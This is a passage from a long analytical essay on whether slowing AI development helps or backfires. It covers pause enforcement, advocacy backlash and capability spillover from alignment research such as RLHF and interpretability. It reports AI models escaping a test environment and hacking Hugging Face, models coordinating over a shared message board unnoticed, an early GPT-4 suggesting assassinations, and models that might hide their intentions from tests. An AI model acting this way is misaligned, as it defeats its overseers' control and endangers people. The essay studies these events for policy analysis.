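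The long waits also assume that background risk stays low. In Astral Codex Ten's review of the 2023 pause debate, Scott Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%. But he thought that without AI there was a more than 50% chance that civilisation would be dead or in severe decline within a century, most likely because of engineered diseases. A 50% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.7% a year, which would cut the 45 years in the last row to about seven. Alexander expected most of these problems to take a few generations to become critical, so the early years of a delay would add less risk than the later ones. He was willing to consider short, carefully designed pauses.

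Background risk could also change during the delay. Carlsmith worries that AI will make biological weapons easier to build faster than defences improve. But weaker AI tools might reduce the danger, and the first years after superintelligence might be dangerous too, in which case we would lose less by waiting. Medical advances could also reduce what individuals lose. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that a treatment will cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. They would then lose less by waiting 50 years for superintelligence than people today would lose by waiting ten.

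Carlsmith concludes that a well-run civilisation would delay superintelligence for at least a few years, and possibly much longer. He thinks the easiest safety work would reduce AI risk by more than the break-even amount in those years, but he is less sure about later decades.

### A pause that never ends

These calculations assume that people will end the delay at the right moment. Matthew Barnett, who worries about a pause with no end date, collected examples of pauses that ended and pauses that lasted. Scientists lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, and the United States later lifted its 2014 pause on funding experiments that make viruses more dangerous. But the 1958 halt to nuclear tests above ground became a treaty in 1963, and many countries still ban human cloning. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany ordered a three-month shutdown of some of its nuclear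 power stations, which became part of a plan to close them all.

A government can also stop a technology without banning it. Barnett notes that American nuclear capacity hardly grew after 1990, even though building new plants remained legal. In 2023 he estimated a 10 to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date.

He expected governments to keep extending a temporary pause because nobody could prove that a new system was safe. Good behaviour in tests would not be proof, since the main fear is of an AI that hides its intentions. Bostrom adds that people give far more weight to immediate costs than to distant ones, so a government that has set a launch date may keep postponing it, as a swimmer may hesitate at the edge of cold water. Even if they weighed costs consistently over time, the people in charge might always be healthy enough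 to prefer waiting a few more decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement unless a single country or international body controlled the decision.

How much this matters depends on how good a future without superintelligence would be. Suppose a pause cuts AI risk from 20% to 15% but has probability *q* of never ending. If a successful superintelligence is worth 1, a catastrophe 0 and a world that never builds superintelligence *b*, the pause is worthwhile when *q* is below 0.05/(0.85 − *b*). The limit is about 6% if *b* is 0 and 14% if *b* is 0.5. If *b* is 0.8 or more, even a permanent pause is no worse than launching without a pause. Barnett's 10 to 50% covers delays of more than ten years, which need not be permanent, so it is not an estimate of *q*.

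Barnett's precedents show that temporary bans can last beyond their original purpose, but they are weaker evidence about an AI ban. As Barnett himself notes, giving up cloning or nuclear tests cost most countries little money, whereas a country that resumed AI development could become extremely rich. He concludes that a ban could last more than a few decades only under something like a global police state.

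Alexander was less sure that a long delay would require a police state. He pointed out that California has managed to "effectively ban building houses" without one, which he thought would have surprised people a century ago. Barnett replied by email that the Supreme Court had upheld zoning as early as 1926, and that some people at the time had feared this very outcome. He also thought that a ban on AI, unlike zoning, can't have exceptions, because an American ban would achieve little if developers could train the same system in Switzerland. Alexander still thought that burdensome rules could "maybe" hold AI back for decades, and that this was more likely than a global police state.

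### The power needed to enforce one

Carlsmith worries most that capability restraint could do net harm by concentrating power. This worry is not mainly about ordinary domestic regulation. The US Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft without building any, and several companies can still compete to make planes. An AI regulator could likewise approve or forbid systems without owning one.

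Between countries, it is much harder to find a neutral body to do this. The countries that enforce the rules may also control the most advanced AI, especially if they merge their research into one project or if one of them uses military superiority to make the others comply. A government that held both powers could abuse them in ways that an aviation regulator can't. Bostrom also worries that if a national moratorium exempted military projects, AI research could move into secret programmes with less democratic oversight, which might make it easier for a leader to seize power.

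A long pause also needs more intrusive enforcement than a short one. Barnett estimated in 2023 that it might eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about a million dollars' worth of computing power at that year's prices. As chips and methods improve, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller computers, as well as researchers who might be working on better algorithms. Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed to prevent all secret algorithmic research much more frightening than inspections of data centres. He thinks chip controls would probably be enough for a pause of a few years, so a pause that short may not need that surveillance.

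Alexander called it "silly" to worry about world dictatorships here, because treaties usually fail when countries don't sign them or when they prove ineffective, as with the Kyoto climate agreement and the United Nations. He argued that the public might support a ban on AI, but not once it interfered with people's laptops or required their country to give up its sovereignty. In the same debate, according to Astral Codex Ten, Nora Belrose argued that a successful pause treaty would need some degree of global tyranny. David Manheim, who favoured a pause, answered that most treaties do some good without fully succeeding, and that none had yet led to tyranny.

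The record of treaties supports Alexander's prediction about what would happen if governments tried a ban, but it doesn't show that a ban could last for decades without harsh enforcement. A weak treaty would leave people free, but it would let the least cooperative countries keep developing AI. Alexander allowed for one exception, which is that if an AI did something as shocking as launching nuclear weapons, governments might overreact and accept controls they would otherwise refuse.

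Carlsmith points out that AI could also concentrate power if its development isn't restrained, because a company or government could win the race. A delay could give countries time to strengthen the limits on such power. To limit the power of those who enforce the delay, he suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring openness and setting dates on which their powers expire. Expiry dates would also make a permanent pause less likely, although a date known in advance could bring back the problem of a sudden release.

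## How attempts to slow AI can speed it up or provoke a backlash

An attempt to slow AI can do harm without delaying anything. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, listed several ways this could happen in a comment on Larsen and colleagues' original post. He called the comment a quick rant and said he had probably put parts of it too strongly. He feared that warnings would attract people to AI, that vague concern would lead to power struggles and bad rules, that people who joined AI companies to gain influence would mainly help them build AI, and that political work would damage the judgement and honesty of those who did it. He wasn't very worried about annoying AI researchers.

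### Warnings that recruit builders

Campaigners can't explain why AI might be catastrophic without explaining how powerful it might become. Habryka thought people who heard this mostly became more eager to help build it, because they wanted a say in how it would be used. He thought this was a mistake, since he expected the greatest danger to come from accidents, which can happen whatever the builders intend.

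The history of the leading AI companies is the best evidence for this objection. Shane Legg already saw advanced AI as a threat to human survival when he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. In a 2015 email that later came out in court, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The two co-founded OpenAI with others that December. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky, who now campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, had done more to speed up AGI than anyone else. Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

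Anthropic's founders also left OpenAI partly out of concern about safety. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that they felt OpenAI's leaders weren't taking the issues seriously. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1.4 billion to nearly $4.5 billion between March and July 2025, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as dominating the frontier by September 2026. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause, and that July he announced a new AI company, xAI.

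The evidence is strongest for OpenAI, because the email was written before the company existed and gives a reason for building AI. Altman's tweet is weaker evidence, since he was looking back and may have wanted to tease a critic. Musk had fallen out with OpenAI, which gave him other reasons to start a rival. None of this shows how much sooner dangerous AI will arrive, because Google and others would have continued without these companies. And if Christiano is right that faster progress did good until about the time of GPT-3, the earliest part of any speed-up may have been harmless.

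In a later discussion with Larsen, the alignment researcher John Wentworth described Musk as one of the first prominent people successfully persuaded that AI was dangerous. Musk decided that the problem was too little access to AGI, and funded a laboratory that was supposed to share its models. Wentworth said it was not unusual to think this did more harm than all other efforts to warn people about AI did good. He advised campaigners to find out who controls a particular decision, such as whether to publish a result, and explain the reasoning until that person understands why the decision is right.

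Larsen agreed that persuasion could backfire and preferred to focus on companies already trying to build AGI. One reader complained that Musk was a cherry-picked example and asked about Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who funds a lot of AI safety work. Moskovitz should be counted too, but the number of people persuaded can be a misleading measure of a campaign's effect. If 999 people each delay AI by a day and one person founds a company that brings it forward by three years, the campaign has sped AI up by about three months.

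This objection was stronger in 2022 than it is now. Investors and governments already know that AI is powerful, so another warning probably leads fewer people to build it than it would have in 2015.

### Concern that turns into a fight over control

Habryka doubted that making the world more "safety concerned" would slow anyone down. He expected people to divide into camps, argue over who should control AI and make worse decisions as a result. Altman's email to Musk fits this prediction, since he proposed to address the danger by beating Google.

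Something similar happened in July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms* reports that prominent industry figures united to promote open-weight models, while others opposed them and a third group asked governments for ways to slow AI down. Some people therefore responded to a frightening incident by promoting models that nobody can withdraw after release.

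The same problem arises between countries. When Amodei called for slower development that September, he also wanted to keep advanced chips from China to stop it from overtaking the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Alberto reports that China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The accusation is self-serving, but Amodei did want to preserve an American lead. His plan ends with global coordination, which will be harder if China sees the earlier steps as an attack.

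### Rules that displace safety

Habryka thought public concern could also produce rules that make AI less safe. He cited nuclear power as an example, blaming environmentalists for most of the opposition to a technology that could have served their goals and saying that strict rules on reactor design had not made reactors safer. He expected a law requiring transparent AI to make AI less transparent, because legislators would misunderstand what transparency involves.

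Nuclear power is only one case. Governments also regulate commercial aviation closely, and it is very safe. It is more useful to ask whether a rule tests something that affects safety or something that a company can satisfy on paper. Wentworth similarly argued that once a company rewards staff for products that pass an evaluation, the staff have a reason to game it, even if they all know vaguely that AI is dangerous.

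California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, is an early test. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with the law and kept a separate policy it actually uses. Habryka's argument would require the law to displace Anthropic's own policy, but if thezvi is right, the law mostly added paperwork and left that policy in place.

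TW123 defended spreading good safety habits, or a safety culture. Habryka replied that the real safety culture was "just 'sanity'", and that getting people to care about safety did little good if they couldn't follow a long argument or their incentives kept them from considering a new one. TW123 largely agreed. Both wanted people to think more clearly about AI, which is much harder to require by law than reporting.

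### Joining AI companies to influence them

By 2022, some talented people had joined AI companies to gain influence and trust, but Habryka thought they had mainly helped build AGI faster and had gained very little influence. Amodei's career illustrates this concern. At OpenAI he led work on GPT-3, which Big Technology describes as the seeds of ChatGPT, and then he left to start a competitor.

One commenter replied that Larsen and colleagues' post had not told anyone to join OpenAI to change it from the inside. Their follow-up did suggest joining safety and governance teams, but Rohin distinguished those roles from jobs that improve capabilities. He expected most experts who worried about the capabilities jobs to be happy with the safety and governance roles. The distinction helps, but a safety team's research can still make models more capable.

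By 2026, insiders also had some influence. That July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about slowing AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei, four of his co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. Governments are more likely to listen to these insiders than to outside critics, and some of them help decide when their companies train a model. But they have this influence because they helped build the models that now worry them, so it doesn't refute Habryka's claim about the harm.

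### What campaigning does to campaigners

Habryka thought the greatest risk was to the campaigners themselves. Finding a mistake helps a group that is trying to answer a difficult question, but it is inconvenient for a group trying to win a political fight, whose members may be tempted to exaggerate or lie. Habryka expected the most honest people to leave and terms such as "alignment" to become vague, even among those who stayed. He advised young people in particular not to spend their first few years in the field converting others.

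One commenter asked why they shouldn't sacrifice a little honesty for political power when the world was at stake, and become honest again afterwards. Habryka answered that people who had given up some honesty would care less about getting it back. He also thought good judgement would matter most when AI began to disrupt the world. As an example, he said his community had noticed Covid early but then handled it badly by staying locked down too long. Another commenter added that people give power to those they trust not to abuse it, so dishonesty may not even win power.

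Larsen and colleagues replied that the main claims they wanted to spread were well supported, and that good outreach would let critics show them where they were wrong. Seminars with AI researchers do allow this, but a campaign for legislation has a much larger audience that seldom has time to argue back.

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* shows how difficult it is to be both frank and persuasive. It says that AI could advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, but doesn't mention extinction. thezvi's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* praises this omission as one of several choices that let people with different views of the danger sign. The letter doesn't exaggerate, and the omission isn't a lie, but a reader could easily miss how afraid some of the signatories are. Nobody has measured whether campaigning impairs campaigners' judgement, so Habryka's objection rests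 mainly on his experience of such groups.

### Can a clumsy attempt prevent later cooperation?

Critics of Larsen and colleagues also worried about harm to other people's work. One reader argued that if someone tries alignment research and produces nothing, the result is the same as if she had gone into web design, but if she lectures AI researchers and annoys them, they may refuse to work with more skilful people later. The reader had seen AI researchers express contempt online for anyone who seemed to want to slow them down.

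On this view, the risk grows with the number of people who try. If each person has a 1% chance of doing lasting damage to relations with AI researchers, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 10% with 10 people and 78% with 150 people, half the field in 2022. Choosing people carefully would then matter more than recruiting many. Larsen and colleagues agreed that preaching to AI companies would probably fail, and wanted outreach done by people who understood the technical arguments, could see other points of view and had good advisers.

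But the calculation assumes that one bad encounter can spoil relations for everyone, and events since 2022 suggest that they can recover. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in the open letter that Musk signed. No leading company announced such a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he criticised the letter for missing technical detail and did not say that it had influenced him.

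The letter didn't end cooperation either. That May, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and in November the British government held an international summit on AI safety. The letter may have helped by making the subject respectable, but millions of people had also just seen what ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do. We can't isolate the letter's effect because no similar country had the models but not the letter.

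Opinion polls also can't separate the effect of warnings about AI from the effect of chatbots. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, when both were spreading. Experiments can isolate the effect of warnings. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed different headlines about AI to 10,800 people in three survey experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

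That is evidence against one kind of backlash, in which talk of extinction crowds out other concerns. The study did not test whether people afterwards wanted to work in AI, or how they would react to years of warnings from a group they distrusted. A commenter who returned to the 2022 discussion in January 2024 reported that educated left-leaning people online mostly saw the extinction risk as hype that companies used to get favourable regulation. This is one person's impression, but a survey of reactions to a few headlines could easily miss such an effect.

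### Political backlash in 2025 and 2026

Carlsmith worries that a badly judged attempt at restraint could polarise people without making AI any safer. American politics has provided some evidence of this since 2025. That August, investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. It soon chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety bill, as its first target. Anthropic later gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side.

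Opponents of regulation also tried to stop states from passing their own AI laws. FedScoop's *White House gives Congress its AI policy wishlist in new legislative framework* reports that the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on such laws by 99 votes to 1 in 2025. Trump signed an order against state AI regulation that December. In February 2026, the White House told Utah lawmakers that a bill requiring large AI developers to publish their safety plans was "unfixable", according to Mondaq's *White House AI Policy Update*. The bill had been introduced by a Republican and passed a committee unanimously. The following month, the White House asked Congress to override state laws on how developers build models (Gold 2026, *The White House just laid out how it wants to regulate AI*).

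Companies usually resist regulation, whoever proposes it, so the backlash can't all be blamed on people who warn about AI catastrophe, though they did support some of the bills that the industry opposed. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that 50 different sets of state rules would stifle innovation and endanger America's lead, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). Many of the state laws deal with matters such as deepfakes, discrimination and chatbots that encourage suicide, which would have attracted legislators' attention without any warnings about superintelligence. The New York and Utah cases are better evidence that such warnings contributed to the backlash, because those bills targeted the most powerful models.

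The dispute has not split neatly along party lines either. Republican senator Marsha Blackburn helped defeat the proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws, and Texas passed its own AI law with support from both parties. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the ban suggests that the industry's allies can provoke a backlash too.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* asked for less than the 2023 letter had. It requested American support for an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. Thezvi points out that it asked to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one, and says many opponents ignored the difference.

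Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, and that Altman suggested in a podcast that the pace of AI development might have to slow to give society time to adapt. The signatories agreed on little beyond the request. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberately controlling the pace would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a planned response to a panicked one.

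Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked companies to admit permanent outside evaluators and democracies to agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. He also asked governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported him.

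Trump rejected a slowdown, telling reporters within two days that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Hallas (2026), in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, writes that he largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering, which put him at odds with industry leaders and Congress. His reaction is poor evidence that the essay caused a backlash, because his administration had opposed AI regulation since long before September. A president's statements in the first two days also don't reliably predict what his government will eventually accept.

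The essay did make some people suspicious of Amodei's motives, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. The shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before his second essay announced the delay to the company's next model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that warnings about AI also serve as advertising, and that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the delay was real. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the news, but the article admits that funds also had to buy them that day because the company was joining a major stock index.

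Doubts about whether companies keep their promises could also make later warnings less effective. Thezvi writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. If outsiders conclude that calls for restraint are marketing, they may ignore a later call backed by better evidence.

### Did advocacy or incidents slow the developers?

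Advocacy may have prompted OpenAI's slowdown, but the timing doesn't establish this. OpenAI announced the slowdown in August, about three weeks after the employees' letter and a week after Senator Bernie Sanders's letter asking the companies to stop developing AI. The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, a Russian article based on reporting by *The Guardian*, says OpenAI would not reveal exactly when the slowdown began, so it could have started before either letter.

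OpenAI itself gave two reasons for the pause, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. They were the attack on Hugging Face and preliminary results suggesting that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack skill in the company's safety rules. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, also links the pause to the escaped model. This evidence was serious enough to explain the pause by itself, though a company might prefer to say that it was responding to evidence rather than to pressure.

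Anthropic's reasons are similar. In June Amodei wrote that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become "undeniable", above all because of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's own models. In his September essay he attributed his harder position to the Hugging Face attack and the growing use of AI to build its successors. The delay he announced in November also predated that month's essay. Tech Trenches found it in Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, in which the company told investors that it had postponed training by more than a month to protect its models from theft. A false statement there could have had legal consequences, so the prospectus is better evidence of the company's reasons than an essay.

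The incidents were therefore probably the immediate cause of both slowdowns, but earlier work to buy time may have affected how the companies responded. OpenAI had already decided which test results would count as critical and had assigned people to look for them. It said it had slowed down to meet its own safety standards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Without those standards, the same results might have led only to an argument about whether they were alarming. Larsen and colleagues had hoped evaluations would work much like this, though nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved without them.

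In his discussion with Wentworth, Larsen imagined a junior OpenAI employee noticing during training that a model was rapidly becoming superhuman, stopping the run and alerting the company's leaders, who then agreed a pause with DeepMind. But in 2026, according to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to what was effectively a shared message board, and discovered this only after the models had hacked another company. General concern among the staff had not been enough to catch the problem.

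The contrast with 2023 suggests that timing matters. The 2023 letter asked for an immediate halt before any model had caused a comparable incident, and no leading company complied. In 2026 the employees asked only for preparation, and OpenAI then paused some of its training without waiting for the international tools they had requested. Models were far more capable by then, so the wording of the letters can't explain the whole difference. But if companies slow down mainly after something alarming happens, preparing tests, thresholds and agreements is likely to buy more time than campaigning for an immediate stop, and it gives fewer people a reason to join the race or fight back.

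## How alignment research can speed up AI capabilities

Technical alignment research can also bring dangerous AI closer. Capability spillover is the part of a safety result that makes AI systems more capable or makes them arrive sooner. If this spillover is large, a researcher who switches from alignment research to buying time gives up less than she thinks, and some researchers may do net harm by continuing alignment research.

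In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) want governments and foundations to fund alignment research, and expect it to do a lot of good. But they think safety depends on how fast safeguards improve relative to capabilities, and that some alignment work helps capabilities more than it helps safeguards. They call this the relative progress problem.

### How safety work reaches capabilities

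A system that does what its developer intends is a better product, so it earns more money, attracts more investment and may help its developer build the next system. But it isn't necessarily safer. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible, and only afterwards to be harmless. Guest and colleagues quote Labenz, who tested the early version and found that it tried to satisfy any request, however vile. When he pretended to be an extremist who wanted to slow AI down, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named specific people.

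Knowledge from alignment research can also speed up capabilities, because someone who works out how a model does a task may see how to make it do the task better. A safety researcher at an AI company learns to train large models and can later move to a team that makes them more capable. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, an essay critical of such fears, quotes thezvi's warning that people who go into AI to help usually end up working on capabilities.

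Safety staff can also improve a company's reputation. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* objects to recruitment material that describes Anthropic as working to build reliable AI, because this makes developers look more careful than they have been. A company can gain staff and prestige this way even if its safety team never discovers anything.

### The dispute over human feedback

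Most of the argument about spillover concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare several answers a model has given to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model to predict how people would rate any answer, then adjust the first model until its answers get high predicted ratings.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He never thought RLHF would be enough, since raters can be fooled and a system might hide its intentions until it was too late. He hoped to address these problems with more complicated methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge. But those methods also need expensive human judgements, which most researchers he spoke to before 2017 considered impractical,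 so he wanted to show that the basic version worked. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people from the start instead of simulated feedback.

The critics' main evidence is ChatGPT. In a comment on the post, Habryka wrote that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, mostly because of RLHF. He also doubted that anyone else would soon have done the same work. Anthropic was the only other laboratory focused on capabilities that had built its own RLHF system by then, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

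Christiano thought RLHF had made little difference to profits so far. He argued that developers could get nearly the same results by training a model to imitate good answers, and that they would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became commercially important. He compared withholding it to opposing improvements in the tax code so that people would resent taxes more, which would make paying taxes more painful without necessarily reducing government spending.

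He also thought later catch-up would cancel most of any delay, because without RLHF people would have underestimated AI for longer and then rushed to invest faster when they noticed their mistake. This is the overhang argument applied to public attention, and again nobody knows how much of the lost time investors would make up.

### How much time did it cost?

In a footnote added much later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models made him one of the 100 people who did most to speed up AI in those years, though not one of the top ten. He estimated that he sped it up by a few tenths of a percent, or a few days (0.3% of four years is a little over four days).

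Christiano and Habryka disagreed less than it first appeared. Habryka explained that his $10 billion was an addition to total AI investment, which was $200 to $500 billion in 2023 if you count internal spending by large technology companies. Christiano replied that with such a broad definition, he could probably accept an increase of 2 to 5%. He guessed that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly into AGI than most AI spending does. He also saw some chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between Google and Microsoft.

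RLHF accounts for only part of the speedup from ChatGPT. Habryka attributed at least half of the speedup to RLHF, which comes to four to eight weeks if the share is exactly half. Christiano thought a chatbot trained on good example conversations would have had much the same effect, so his estimate for RLHF must be well below the one to four weeks he gave for ChatGPT. Even Habryka's estimate is therefore a matter of months, though eight weeks is still a real loss, equal to about 46 researcher-years for a field of 300 people.

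If RLHF was inevitable, Christiano's early work on it did less harm but also less good. Habryka complained that people had defended their work on RLHF by saying that it might not happen without them. Christiano answered that doing it early let researchers start sooner on the next problem, but conceded that the next steps had disappointed him. He had expected debate and similar methods to work on fairly small models, and was wrong about the size by a factor of about 100. The complaint about ChatGPT persuaded him less than the argument that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied methods that suited smaller models. He thought that if safety-minded people had done harm, it was mainly by helping to train language models at all.

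### Separating RLHF from scale

ChatGPT had a much better underlying model than GPT-3, OpenAI had trained it for conversation, and anyone could use it on a free website. Christiano thought these differences mattered more than RLHF, because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected them to notice by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, and GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT. But OpenAI had used RLHF on GPT-4 too, so we can't tell from its success how the public would have reacted to a model trained without it.

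Two earlier OpenAI models allow a closer comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the model-generated answers that reviewers had rated highest, and used full RLHF for text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons that suggested real but modest improvements. One reader who had tested the older model found ChatGPT far better at dialogue. Neither observation shows the effect of RLHF alone, because OpenAI may have changed other parts of the training. Text-davinci-002 also learned from human ratings, so the comparison can't measure the full value of human feedback.

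Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, seemed to provide another test in February 2023. It behaved so badly with users that Habryka called it "economically unviable". He relied on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Others replied that Microsoft had probably trained it poorly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 did not. Both results could be explained by a suggestion from this exchange that RLHF might improve good answers only slightly but do much more to prevent terrible ones. Companies care a lot about terrible answers when they decide whether to release a product, so ordinary benchmarks would underestimate RLHF's commercial value.

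A better experiment would start with one untuned model and train copies of it in different ways: on example conversations, on highly rated answers, and with full RLHF. Repeating this with models of several sizes would separate the effect of the training method from that of scale. To measure what RLHF adds to a product, the developer could then offer every copy through the same website and compare how long people kept using each one, what they would pay for it and how often it misbehaved. But the public had hardly seen a good chatbot in 2022, and the experiment couldn't recreate those conditions, so RLHF's effect on the race that followed would remain uncertain.

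### Should interpretability researchers publish?

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a trained model, partly so that people can tell whether it is deceiving them. The same understanding could help developers design better models. Nate Soares supports the research but has asked interpretability researchers to keep their work private if it could significantly advance capabilities. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute began keeping its results private by default, unless it explicitly decided to release them.

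*I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that this kind of caution does more harm than good. Alignment researchers do slower and worse work when they can't read each other's results, and the people building the most advanced systems can't apply methods they never hear about. Making a general AI safe will probably require some knowledge of how to build one, so a researcher who avoids every topic with implications for capabilities may also avoid useful ones. The essay also quotes someone involved in the institute's secrecy who later thought the institute had been too cautious and should have shared more.

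One reader of the essay preferred to decide case by case. He would hold back an idea that anyone building AGI was bound to discover, wait for someone else to publish it, and only then discuss the safety work that depended on it. This precaution does little harm if the safety work can wait. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* saw no need for special rules about interpretability, and thought researchers in any field should consider withholding results that they strongly suspect will advance capabilities.

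That debate began partly because of H3, a language model design that some safety researchers saw as a capability gain from interpretability research. In the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, one participant thought H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much in either direction, because most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks matter less than additional computing power. Commenters listed a few exceptions, including attention, which lets a model weigh how relevant other words are to the one it is processing. Attention is now part of nearly every large language model, so one successful idea can affect the whole industry.

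Research on attention also provides a clearer example of spillover. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford University blog post, credits close study of attention's quirks with "numerous fundamental improvements". One such quirk is the attention sink, a word or symbol that receives a lot of attention without contributing much meaning. The post uses this to defend interpretability against people who consider it useless, and encourages researchers to look for more such improvements. But it includes informal experiments that differ from most interpretability work. The post is good evidence that understanding a model can help improve it, but weaker evidence that safety researchers often improve models by accident.

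Accidental improvements are also hard to confirm, because someone has to train models with and without the change, and a safety researcher who does that is doing capabilities research. This favours publishing by default and withholding the occasional result that developers could quickly turn into a better training method.

### What *Safetywashing* measured

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether AI safety tests measure anything different from general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation and gave each model a single capabilities score.

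Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the order is the same, and −100% means it is reversed. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. In the table, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

| Safety test | Correlation with capability |
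|---|---|
| Questions on long passages, used in research on supervising stronger AI (QuALITY) | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Quality of conversation (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Avoiding social stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 28.5% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Not repeating a user's preferred answer (sycophancy) | −66.8% |
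| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

About half of the safety tests that Ren and colleagues studied were closely tied to capability. A company can raise its scores on those tests by training a larger model and then advertise the improvement as progress on safety, a practice the researchers call safetywashing.

Their example of calibration shows how a test can mix the two. A calibrated model that claims to be 80% sure is right 80% of the time. The Brier score, which is better when it is lower, measures the average squared error of a model's stated probabilities. For yes-or-no predictions made with confidence *c*, of which a fraction *a* are right, it equals:

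(*a* − *c*)<sup>2</sup> + *a*(1 − *a*)

The first term measures poor calibration, and the second shrinks as a model that is usually right becomes more accurate. A model with 60% confidence that is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A model with 90% confidence that is right 80% of the time is overconfident but scores 0.17, which is better. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based only on the first term.

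These correlations don't measure spillover directly. They show that more capable models do better on many safety tests, which doesn't mean that research on those tests makes models more capable. But they give some reason to suspect it, because the easiest way to raise such a score may be to make the model more capable. Ren and colleagues say this had happened in scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI whose work people can't fully check. They say researchers increasingly used the term for giving models feedback on their reasoning and making them better at mathematics.

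### What later studies changed

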